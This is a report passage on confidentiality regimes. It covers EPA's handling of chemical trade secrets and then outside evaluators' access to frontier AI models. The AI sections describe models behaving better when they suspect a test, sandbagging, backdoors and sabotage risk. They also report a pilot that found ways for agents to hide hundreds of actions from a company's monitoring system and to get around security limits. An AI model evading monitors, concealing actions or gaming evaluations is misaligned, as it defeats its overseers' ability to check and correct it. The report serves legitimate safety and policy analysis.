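| Other federal employees | They need it for duties under a health or environmental law, or for a specific law enforcement purpose | None |
| Federal contractors | EPA judges that their work under the act requires it, and may set conditions | None |
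| State, local and tribal governments | They request it in writing to administer or enforce a law, and have an agreement with EPA to protect it | 15 days before release |
| Government health and environmental professionals, and treating doctors and nurses | They explain their need in writing and sign a confidentiality agreement | 15 days before release |
| Doctors, poison centers and first responders in an emergency | They reasonably suspect that an emergency exists and that the information will help | As soon as practicable after release |
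| Congressional committees | They ask in writing | 15 days before release |

Anyone who obtains protected information this way and willfully gives it to someone not entitled to it can face a fine and up to a year in prison. This penalty replaces the Trade Secrets Act for information EPA receives under the chemicals law, and it applies directly to contractors as well as officials. Outside scientists whom EPA appoints to an advisory committee as special government employees may see confidential information for their official duties and face the same penalty.

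EPA's *Access to Toxic Substances Control Act Confidential Business Information* (2018) is a guide for people who need chemical data in an emergency. If the company asks for a confidentiality agreement, a doctor can provide it after receiving the information, so treatment does not have to wait. It is also not a crime for the doctor to tell a patient what the patient needs to know for treatment.

#### Challenging a claim

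EPA must review every confidentiality claim for a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of other confidentiality claims. It has 90 days to rule on each claim that requires review, and if it misses the deadline, the claim stands. A missed deadline therefore keeps information secret, as the host could do in the nuclear safety board's case by not answering, although here the regulator already has the information.

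If EPA rejects a confidentiality claim, it must give the company written reasons and normally wait 30 days before releasing anything. If the company sues in that time, EPA generally cannot release the disputed information until the court rules. An outsider can contest a claim by filing a FOIA request. EPA must then review the claim as far as needed to answer the request, and the company must defend it. If EPA still refuses to release the information, the outsider can sue.

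A lawsuit by five environmental groups shows how slow this can be. They sued EPA in March 2020, arguing that the public files on new chemicals were missing documents or had too many redactions. In December 2025 a federal judge ordered EPA to give the groups complete copies of premanufacture notices. Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* (2026) and the Mondaq article put the number of notices at about 84, while Keller and Heckman's *CBI in the Crosshairs* (2026) puts it at several hundred.

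The groups' lawyers could not publish what they read. According to Keller and Heckman's *TSCA CBI Claims Face Heightened Litigation and Imminent Expiration Deadlines* (2026), the court's protective order required them to file secrets under seal, discuss them only in closed hearings, and return or destroy them after the case. These duties are much like those in an NDA, except that a court imposed them.

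EPA began warning the affected companies in January 2026. Arkema, a chemical manufacturer, sued in March to keep its notices from the groups, and EPA missed the March 23 deadline. Bloomberg Law's *Court Delays Release of Chemical Information from Arkema, Others* (2026) reported that the court extended the deadline to May 22 so the parties could try to resolve Arkema's concerns.

The industry had a fair complaint that EPA and the groups had negotiated the protective order without the companies whose secrets it covered. The Mondaq article argues that the order protected those secrets less well than EPA's own procedures. It also questions why the groups needed complete notices to prove that EPA was hiding particular kinds of information. But the groups could hardly identify an improper redaction without seeing the redacted text.

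#### What the public gets

The public can see the redacted notice and the generic name. According to E&E News' *Judge backs enviros on EPA new chemicals disclosure mandates*, Judge Loren AliKhan ruled that EPA must post the nonconfidential parts online within five business days. If EPA approves a claim that the chemical's identity is confidential, it assigns the chemical a code and puts that code on all the nonconfidential information it receives about the chemical. Readers can then connect records about the same chemical without learning what it is.

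The act gives health and safety studies much less protection. EPA may release a study of a chemical already on sale, or of a new one that requires a premanufacture notice, even if the company claims the study is secret. But this rule does not authorize EPA to release information, including a formula or molecular structure, that reveals manufacturing processes or the proportions of a mixture. Most of the argument is over how much those limits cover. If EPA releases a study linking a chemical to liver damage but withholds the chemical's name, workers cannot tell from the study whether they are handling it.

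EPA must also disclose protected information when it determines that disclosure is necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk. It may not weigh the company's financial losses, and it need not warn the company first if the harm is imminent and substantial. If EPA bans a chemical or phases it out, the related secrets presumptively lose protection under the act, though the company can contest this.

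Most confidentiality claims that need substantiation expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again, which it can do any number of times. The first expired in June 2026. National Law Review's *Are Your TSCA Confidentiality Claims Expiring Soon* (2026) reports that EPA's first list had 293 claims due to expire by July 31. EPA expects the process to affect several thousand submissions through the end of 2027, according to Steptoe. Claims for the exempt categories, such as manufacturing processes, have no such time limit.

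### How many claims EPA rejects

GAO reported in 2005, citing EPA officials, that about 95 percent of premanufacture notices for new chemicals contained at least one confidentiality claim. That figure predates the 2016 amendments, and it does not show how much of each notice companies claimed as confidential.

The best recent figures on outcomes are in EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*, which covers cases received from June 22, 2016, to April 1, 2025. EPA counted 25,027 cases with claims subject to review. It had made final decisions in 10,693 of them:

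| Decision | Cases | Share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every reviewed claim | 6,483 | 61 percent |
| Denied every reviewed claim | 3,042 | 28 percent |
| Approved some and denied others | 1,168 | 11 percent |

EPA therefore rejected at least one claim in about 39 percent of the cases it decided. The rate is high enough to suggest that the review matters, but it does not measure the share of all secrecy claims that were unjustified, because the figures leave out claims that the law exempts from review and EPA may deny a claim because the company explained it badly.

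The backlog is harder to judge. EPA's page lists 17,364 cases as still under review and 6,814 as closed without needing a final decision. But subtracting the closed and decided cases from the total leaves only about 7,500 cases, so at least one of EPA's figures must be wrong or count something different.

EPA once very rarely denied confidentiality claims. By June 25, 2019, it had approved every reviewed claim in 523 cases and denied every one in only five, according to National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics*. A year later, EPA reported 882 approvals and 602 denials. It had denied far more claims in that year than in the previous three, but the totals do not show whether it had become stricter or had reached a batch of weaker claims. EPA changed its counting method in 2021, so comparisons with later figures are unreliable.

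### When disclosure takes a company's property

Companies have also argued that the government must pay them if it reveals their secrets. The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), concerned pesticides, which have their own law. A manufacturer cannot sell a pesticide without registering it with EPA and submitting test data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million developing the health, safety and environmental data it submitted.

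Congress had changed the rules for those data twice. Before October 22, 1972, the pesticide law did not address whether EPA could disclose them. Amendments that took effect on that date let companies designate trade secrets and barred EPA from disclosing them. Companies then persuaded several courts that even safety data could count as trade secrets, which kept EPA from publishing much of the evidence behind its decisions. In 1978 Congress opened most health, safety and environmental data to the public but generally protected manufacturing processes and certain details about inert ingredients.

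The 1978 law dealt separately with the risk that rivals would profit from the data. A company that registers a new active ingredient gets ten years of exclusive use of its data. After that period, or if the data had no exclusive period, a later applicant that relies on the data must offer to pay the original company. This requirement ends 15 years after the original company submitted the data. If the companies cannot agree on a price, an arbitrator sets it. The law also bars EPA from giving the data to a foreign or multinational pesticide company without the owner's consent.

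Monsanto argued that these rules took its property without just compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret recognized by state law can be property. It then asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data:

- **Before October 22, 1972:** The government had made no promise of secrecy, so disclosure would not be a taking. The Trade Secrets Act threatened officials with punishment, but it did not guarantee companies that Congress would never authorize disclosure.
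- **From October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978:** The law had promised to protect designated trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking if arbitration did not adequately compensate Monsanto for the lost value.
- **From October 1, 1978:** Monsanto knew the new rules and submitted data anyway to gain the right to sell its products. Disclosure under those rules would not be a taking.

Even for the middle period, Monsanto could seek only money. The Court held that the trial judge should not have stopped EPA from using or disclosing the data. Justice O'Connor would have treated public disclosure of the oldest data as a taking too.

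The trial judge had thought that EPA's decision to register a pesticide and approve its label gave the public all the assurance it needed. The Supreme Court let Congress decide how much disclosure was needed to assure people that a product was safe. A legislature can therefore choose to let outsiders check the regulator's evidence.

Under *Monsanto*, a government can attach a condition to doing business only if the condition is rationally related to a legitimate government interest and the company knows about it before filing. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have exposed the ingredients of cigarette brands. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Monsanto* to a program that took part of farmers' raisin crops. It described *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous pesticides, and it did not regard selling raisins as a special government benefit. Lawmakers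 who want to use the *Monsanto* approach elsewhere, including for AI, would have a stronger legal case if they announced the disclosure rules in advance and tied them to a specific danger.

### What critics and companies say

EPA has complained about excessive secrecy claims since at least 1990. According to vLex's *TSCA §14-Protection of Confidential Information*, EPA and others argued that these claims kept the public from learning about toxic chemicals and prevented EPA from sharing information with Canada and the European Union. A company has an incentive to claim too much because failing to claim a real secret could help a competitor, and an unnecessary claim does it little harm.

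EPA's explanations have not always made it easy to tell good confidentiality claims from bad. The Environmental Defense Fund found that EPA approved 97.8 percent of claims in whole or in part in the agency's early reviews. EPA gave the same one-sentence reason 608 times. Outsiders cannot use such a reason to check a particular decision, though the repetition does not prove that any decision was wrong. A more useful warning sign is the redaction of something a company already gives to others. For example, the groups suing EPA complained that it had withheld safety data sheets, which companies normally give to customers and workers.

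Drug trials offer stronger evidence of harm from secrecy. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared FDA's reviews of 74 studies with what medical journals published about them. Journals published 37 of the 38 studies that FDA had judged positive. Of the other 36, 22 were unpublished and 11 were published in a way that the researchers thought made them look positive. FDA had known about all 74, but doctors who relied on journals saw a much more favorable record. A 2007 law requires companies to post summary results for many trials, but other scientists cannot reanalyze the patient data from summaries alone.

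Independent scientists have no right to read confidential chemical filings. EPA can give them access by hiring them or appointing them to a committee, and a court may let them see documents in a lawsuit. Otherwise, they can read only the public version. This keeps the number of readers small, but it also lets EPA choose nearly all of its own expert critics.

Companies reply that disclosure would discourage research. Duvall and Franz (2018) opposed an EPA policy of revealing chemical identities in safety studies, arguing that it could reduce innovation and drive jobs out of the United States. Bergeson, Roberts and Engler (2019) argued that because safety studies are expensive, decisions about access should take the owner's investment into account. A competitor that gets a study free could use it to register the same chemical in another country.

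These arguments are strongest for formulas and processes, which a rival could copy. They are weaker for safety results, because the law can protect a company's investment without keeping the results secret, as the pesticide law does with exclusive use and compensation. The Supreme Court also noted that Monsanto had continued to expand its research and submit data after the 1978 amendments. This counts against the prediction that disclosure would make companies stop filing, although one company's behavior cannot show which products others decided not to develop. Companies can also respond in less obvious ways, such as by skipping studies that the law does not require.

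### What an NDA does not supply

An evaluator with an NDA can promise secrecy as firmly as an EPA contractor can. But a developer may still release its model after refusing to show an evaluator something, whereas a company may not make a new chemical without filing a premanufacture notice.

The regulator also has powers over the secret after receiving it. EPA can reject a claim of confidentiality, and the company must go to court to stop the release. An evaluator who thinks a developer is keeping too much confidential has no such power. The chemicals law lets committees of Congress see the information and requires EPA to disclose it when public health is at stake. An NDA has these exceptions only if the parties write them in or other law provides them.

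Parties to an AI evaluation could copy some of these rules by contract. They could require the developer to give a reason for each redaction, name someone outside the company to settle disputes, and set a date when confidentiality ends. They could also let the evaluator warn a named official at once about a serious danger and notify the developer afterward. Unlike EPA's rules, the contract should provide that a redaction lapses if nobody rules on it by the deadline.

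## Access by agreement at AI companies, from 2023 to mid-2026

In 2023 a few outsiders could question unreleased AI models. By 2026 some of these outsiders were reading unredacted internal safety reports. AI developers gave this access voluntarily, whereas chemical companies must file their secrets with the EPA. Each developer could decide by contract how much to show, to whom and on what terms.

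### The first pilots and the gap that followed

METR carried out its 2023 pilots on GPT-4 and Claude under NDA, with no formal assurance that either company would consider the results when deciding whether to release a model. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it acknowledged in the system card, the document describing the model's testing, that nobody could reliably judge the model's risky abilities without further tests.

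METR wanted formal arrangements that guaranteed access but did not yet have any. In 2024 a critic who tracked the companies' safety practices complained that outside evaluators rarely saw a model before its release. Going by public information, METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023. Google was an exception that the critic had at first overlooked. It had let outside groups test a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro (a copy saved at one stage of its training) for several weeks, with the option of turning off the safety filters. The groups could query the model but not inspect its internals.

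Some of the obstacles were practical. Anthropic had said that working with METR took a lot of scientific and engineering support. Someone involved in the work later explained that Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models just when METR needed one that stayed online, and that both organizations kept changing their contacts. A company that wants the testing enough can reduce these problems by setting up outside accounts once and naming one person to deal with evaluators.

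### What a company can grant

Access improved unevenly after 2024. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the access a company can give into use of the model, information about it, and time.

They describe three depths of access to the model itself. With black-box access, the evaluator sends requests and reads the output, which may include the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Grey-box access adds some ways to alter the model or see inside it, such as fine-tuning it or viewing the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine and change the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. Evaluators can have full white-box access through an interface while the weights stay on the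 company's servers.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list many of the same needs. Most gaps in access make a dangerous model look safer than it is, but some can make a model look more capable than it is:

| What the evaluator lacks | The likely error |
|---|---|
| The model before its release | Public safeguards hide what the model can do, and dangers come to light too late |
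| A version without safeguards | The evaluator mistakes a refusal for an inability |
| The chain of thought | A model that does badly on purpose looks incapable |
| Fine-tuning | An ability that a little more training would bring out seems absent |
| Probabilities of possible next words | An estimate from a small sample of answers is too high or too low |
| Activations | A model that recognizes a test without mentioning it looks well behaved |
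| Training data | A memorized answer looks like a general skill |
| The tools and instructions used in the real product | The model does worse in the test than it would in use |
| The company's own test results | Badly run tests and omitted results go unnoticed |
| Reliable version labels | Readers apply findings about one version to another |
| Conversations with staff | Mistakes in the company's written answers survive |
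| Time | Only obvious problems turn up, and the evaluator cannot repair failed tests |

One kind of access often cannot make up for a lack of another. Charnock and colleagues point out that a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input, may be very hard to find from outside even with the complete training data. More documents also help little without time to read them.

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels:

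- Access Level 1 gives black-box access, including to versions without safeguards and to the chain of thought, with basic information and at least 20 business days.
- Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests.
- Access Level 3 adds activations, full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data, and allows more than 20 business days.

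The 20 days come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which treats that period as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specializes in deception by AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is less time than the lowest level requires. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access to a proprietary model, though they worked from public information and may have missed private arrangements.

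#### Why reading the answers may not be enough

An evaluator's results mean less if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the evaluation group AVERI, describes a joint experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed chain-of-thought passages in which o3 considered that it might be under evaluation, its rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access could not have run this experiment, because it requires editing the chain of thought.

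Even a model's chain of thought may leave out important information. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for awareness the model put into words. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should therefore get the same kinds of access as the company's own testers, unless the company can show that they do not need it. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from such a rule. But the rule has a practical advantage, because a company cannot easily call a method impossible or too dangerous after using it in its own tests.

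Deeper access carries risks for the company. An outsider can work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, and notes from a fine-tuning test may show criminals how to get around safeguards. An evaluator who works with several developers might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks with on-site work, temporary accounts and access logs, and that Access Level 2 is "clearly within reach" today. Their confidence seems reasonable for fine-tuning and word probabilities, which companies have already offered to some outsiders. It is harder to judge for activations, because companies have so little experience giving evaluators that access.

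### What evaluators need to hide from the company

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a company's engineers see the questions, they may end up in the training data, and the next model can score well by memorizing them. Questions about hacking or weapons may also be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues call it a "mutual privacy problem" when each side needs information that the other wants to keep private.

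A company that knows a test's method may be able to cheat on it. Volkswagen programmed cars to recognize the public conditions of the American government's emissions test and to run their pollution controls differently on the road. An AI company usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout, so it would not need software to detect the test. It could supply one version for testing and release another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identification number, which would let an evaluator check for a swap without learning how the model works.

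Evaluators usually use a model on the company's servers, so the company can see what they type. Senate staff took the same risk when they read CIA records on the agency's network. Some developers offer not to keep the data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The organizers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set off the company's servers.

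Companies have two fair reasons to watch evaluators work. They need to know that the evaluators are staying within agreed limits, and their engineers may be able to improve the test. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behavior in the 2023 test of Claude if they had known more about the approach. A neutral third party could run the test and tell each side only what it needs to know, though the company would have to give up some control. More simply, the evaluator could share its general approach but withhold the questions and scoring rules until it has finished.

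### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

Most of these contracts are secret, but in November 2025 OpenAI published extracts from some of its own. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also reports that GPT-5's testers received early checkpoints and some of the company's test results, and that some testers had versions with fewer safeguards or direct access to the chain of thought. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, in money or free use of its models, though some decline it. The company says payment never depends on the result.

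Before OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make them through fine-tuning. Few organizations outside the large AI companies could repeat such an expensive experiment, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods and results over several weeks rather than run their own tests. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Such a review may be the better use of an evaluator's time when an experiment is too expensive to repeat, but the reviewers depend on the company's data.

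Under the extracts, a tester may use its work for noncommercial research and publication, but it needs written permission before revealing confidential information and must submit any text to OpenAI for written approval before publishing it. Confidential information includes the output of unreleased models, the tester's findings from them and the terms of the contract.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The published clause on approval does not limit the company to those grounds, and it sets no deadline for a response. The definition of an unreleased model also includes unreleased "versions and snapshots", so on a plain reading, a tester's findings about an early checkpoint could stay confidential after OpenAI releases a later version of the same model.

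In another extract, most confidentiality duties end two years after disclosure, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. The extract also permits disclosures required by law, provided the recipient tries to limit them and lets the other party take part in the proceedings. OpenAI calls the extracts illustrative, so a particular tester may have signed better or worse terms. METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular have published work on OpenAI's models after OpenAI reviewed it. These publications show that OpenAI gives approval, but they don't show what it has refused or changed.

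### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025, Anthropic began giving METR a different task, which was to check reports in which the company argued that its models posed little risk. METR did this using some of the evidence that the public could not see. The first report was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

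For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small team the draft report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 both with and without its planned redactions. The team could also read a critical review by an internal Anthropic group and sample data from earlier tests. It worked from August 20 to late October, asked Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel and was allowed to compare notes with Apollo.

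#### Checking the company's answers

METR gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of statements that had to be true for METR's reasoning to hold. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and explain why. One statement was that Anthropic had not trained the model to hide an ability. Another was that METR had received everything researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous capabilities. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers.

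Anthropic invited employees to volunteer, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately. METR had done only one interview by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies, but it could not learn much about a company of that size from one interview.

A follow-up question was more useful. Anthropic had first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model punished for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which makes its written reasoning less reliable as evidence. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but a reviewer who accepted it without further questions would have relied on a mistake.

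METR had no direct way to check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. It agreed that the risk was very low, but recorded three significant disagreements and nine minor ones. An earlier draft had listed six significant and 17 minor disagreements, some of which Anthropic settled by changing its report. In its public response, Anthropic largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern, and said that more time might have resolved some of the disagreements.

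#### Judging the redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove. METR assessed what kind of material was missing, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. Because Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred in the text, METR could assure readers that the cuts did not affect other parts of the report.

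METR found the 2025 redactions justified on balance. Its own conclusions relied on some missing details about how the models differed, so it asked Anthropic to summarize them. Anthropic added a description of what it had shared.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR judged five redactions individually. Anthropic had labeled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR noted that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had removed the fifth passage for "public safety reasons", and METR thought the label should also mention Anthropic's operational security. METR also thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. These corrections are small, but readers of a redacted report normally have no way to get them.

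The procedure covered only redactions from the written report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and METR did not judge whether those answers should have been in the report. A company could therefore keep its list of redactions short by leaving awkward facts out of the first draft. METR lessened the problem in this case by mentioning some of what it had learned privately, including that one experiment on hidden misbehavior had methodological flaws.

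#### A conclusion that needed other evidence

In spring 2026, METR examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most skeptical answer they could give was that the chance was below 50 percent, which cannot support a claim that something is very unlikely.

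Five employees at first chose other answers, and Anthropic asked them what they had meant. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, correspondence with the company showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

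METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but called the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. It relied instead on its own tests and the absence of credible reports of such automation in the months since the model's release. METR (2026) had reasoned similarly about sabotage, writing that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. An evaluator who must advise before a release will not have this evidence.

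Both times, METR published one review of the report as received and another that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make. METR recommended that readers use the original. Other evaluators should copy this practice, because otherwise a company can make its first version look better than it was by correcting the report before anyone sees the criticism.

The terms gave Anthropic more control over publication than the frank reviews might suggest. In 2025 Anthropic had a right to review METR's text before publication. METR informally understood this right to cover leaks but not METR's conclusions. In spring 2026 Anthropic could veto publication altogether, but it did not use the veto and made no redactions. It also let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so outsiders could have asked what had happened if no review appeared. METR wants future agreements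 to let the company redact only sensitive information, with no other control over publication.

### Four companies and one public report

METR was already trying better terms elsewhere, in a pilot assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR examined whether the AI agents they used internally could start running without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the companies' practices between February 16 and March 16, and did not tie the work to any model's release. Assessing companies independently of releases matters because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before the public hears about it.

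The process had four stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the full chain of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. The company decided which nonpublic facts about itself METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve.

METR also drew on public documents and on a separate exercise in which a tester worked inside Anthropic. A week before planned publication, it sent the four companies a draft as a courtesy, without asking for permission. They could comment, and METR made small edits for accuracy or to add information.

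The companies therefore controlled the publication of many facts but not the overall conclusions. An evaluator that can't publish a detail can still say how worried it is, if the contract leaves that judgment to the evaluator. Under the terms OpenAI published in 2025, the evaluator would have needed approval for the whole text. METR writes that the pilot gave it more direct access to nonpublic information and more editorial independence than earlier evaluations.

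#### What the companies could still do

Until a company had approved the use of its private information, it could leave the pilot for any reason without METR telling the public. METR offered this option partly to protect its working relationships, and it probably made it easier for cautious companies to join. But the published report would not show such an exit, so companies other than those named may have started the pilot. If companies with bad results are the most likely to leave, the pilot will make the industry look safer than it is.

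The companies could also remove or anonymize any private fact about themselves. METR promised to mention a removal only if it considered the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. It stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. Anthropic's sabotage reports were better in this respect because readers could see where each cut was made.

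METR acknowledged holding back in other ways. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful author might drop such a claim about anyone. The worry is that METR made these choices while trying to stay on good terms with the companies, and outsiders cannot tell whether it also left out weak claims that flattered them. Avoiding comparisons is a clearer problem, because a customer or legislator may need to know which company has the weakest safeguards.

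METR stands by its conclusions and says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026 and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public. A modest improvement would be to let a company withdraw quietly before it hands over any information, but to disclose any later withdrawal publicly. METR could also state how many facts each company removed, even if it could not describe them.

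### The case for voluntary access, and its limits

Voluntary access can start quickly. Four competing companies joined METR's pilot without waiting for a legislature to define an AI agent or choose an inspector. Evaluators could also change the procedure as they learned. That would have been harder if a statute had fixed the procedure in 2023, when companies offered little more than a chance to query their models.

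A willing organization may also show reviewers more than a reluctant one would under a legal right of access. The Department of Energy kept internal expert reviews from the nuclear safety board despite the board's statutory right to see them. Anthropic gave METR a draft written by Anthropic's internal critics. It also looked into METR's question about the chain of thought and corrected its earlier answer, where a hostile company could have given a narrow reply that was technically true.

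But the evaluator has little leverage if the company loses interest. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer who dislikes the proposed terms can end the negotiations. The nuclear safety board can report a refusal to Congress and cite the statute, while an evaluator bound by an NDA may be unable to say that it asked for access. A developer that never agrees to talks won't appear in a report, though it may well be the one most in need of review.

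The companies also choose when outside review happens. METR completed its three reviews of Anthropic's reports after the models were already in public use, so the reviews could influence later models but not those releases. In April 2026 Anthropic said that it would show the redacted parts of its risk update on Mythos Preview to some outside reviewers and ask them to judge the redactions. Outside review was still optional for its next large risk report, in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that document, thezvi notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing its directors, had the authority to request an external review but had not done so.

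An evaluator can make a loss of access easier to notice by announcing each review when it begins, as Anthropic allowed METR to do in 2026, and by publishing the terms with the result. It should also state which model version it tested, how long it had and which requests the company refused. An evaluator that negotiates the right before signing can say, before it starts work, which of these disclosures the contract forbids.

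## Writing the terms for evaluators who work inside an AI company

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with about the same access as an employee. They still had to settle which staff an evaluator could question, what it could publish and what the company could remove. The agreements of October and November differed widely on these terms.

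### The September pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea of evaluators working inside an AI company in an essay. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said its evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it built and deployed models. It acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding were still unsettled. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge on September 12. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his promise of "employee-like access" to internal systems.

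A promise to give an evaluator the same access as employees is vague, because employees of an AI company do not all see the same things. An engineer who trains models may see code that the sales staff never see, and both may lack access to the legal department's files. A contract can make the promise precise by naming a team whose access the evaluator will share.

On September 22 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers often accept such a delay because attackers can exploit a published flaw until someone fixes it. This reason is weaker when the finding is that a company tested a model badly. A contract that allows time for repairs should specify how much.

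Publication was the hardest point to negotiate. In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. A later Reuters story, carried by NDTV, cited a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had recently become more open. Another source said the two sides kept getting stuck because the information a company most wants to protect may be the same information that shows how risky a model is.

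A pilot at OpenAI that summer shows the terms evaluators had accepted before the pledges. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined how OpenAI monitored its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the devices it lent them never left the building.

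The evaluators found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security limits and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, which the company had a right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators said they had not verified this.

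### What METR asked for in October

METR published its own proposals on October 14. NDTV reports that METR wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For tests of unreleased models, METR wrote that evaluators would "ideally" have the access to code and infrastructure typical of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that this included training code and the company's simulation tools.

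METR's comparison with an employee "studying similar questions" is more useful than the general promise of employee-like access, because both sides can check which files the company's own safety researchers can open. An evaluator who cannot open the same files then has a specific complaint.

METR's approach to transparency also calls for letting the evaluator say whether the company redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers need both disclosures because the number of redactions does not show how much they matter.

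### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15, as part of a system with three levels of access:

| Tier | Who is in it | What evaluators see | May they publish without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow review | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Material for a tightly defined investigation | No |
| Middle tier | Reuters' account names nobody | More information than in a narrow review | Yes, with redactions they may publicly challenge |
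| Employee-like access | METR | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Yes, on terms similar to the middle tier |

After publishing a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterward. A trial period like this lets a company see whether a new reviewer can keep secrets. It also gives a reviewer hoping for better terms a reason to be agreeable, so the company should say in advance what a reviewer has to do to get them.

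Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, on early and more limited terms.

#### What METR's six staff received

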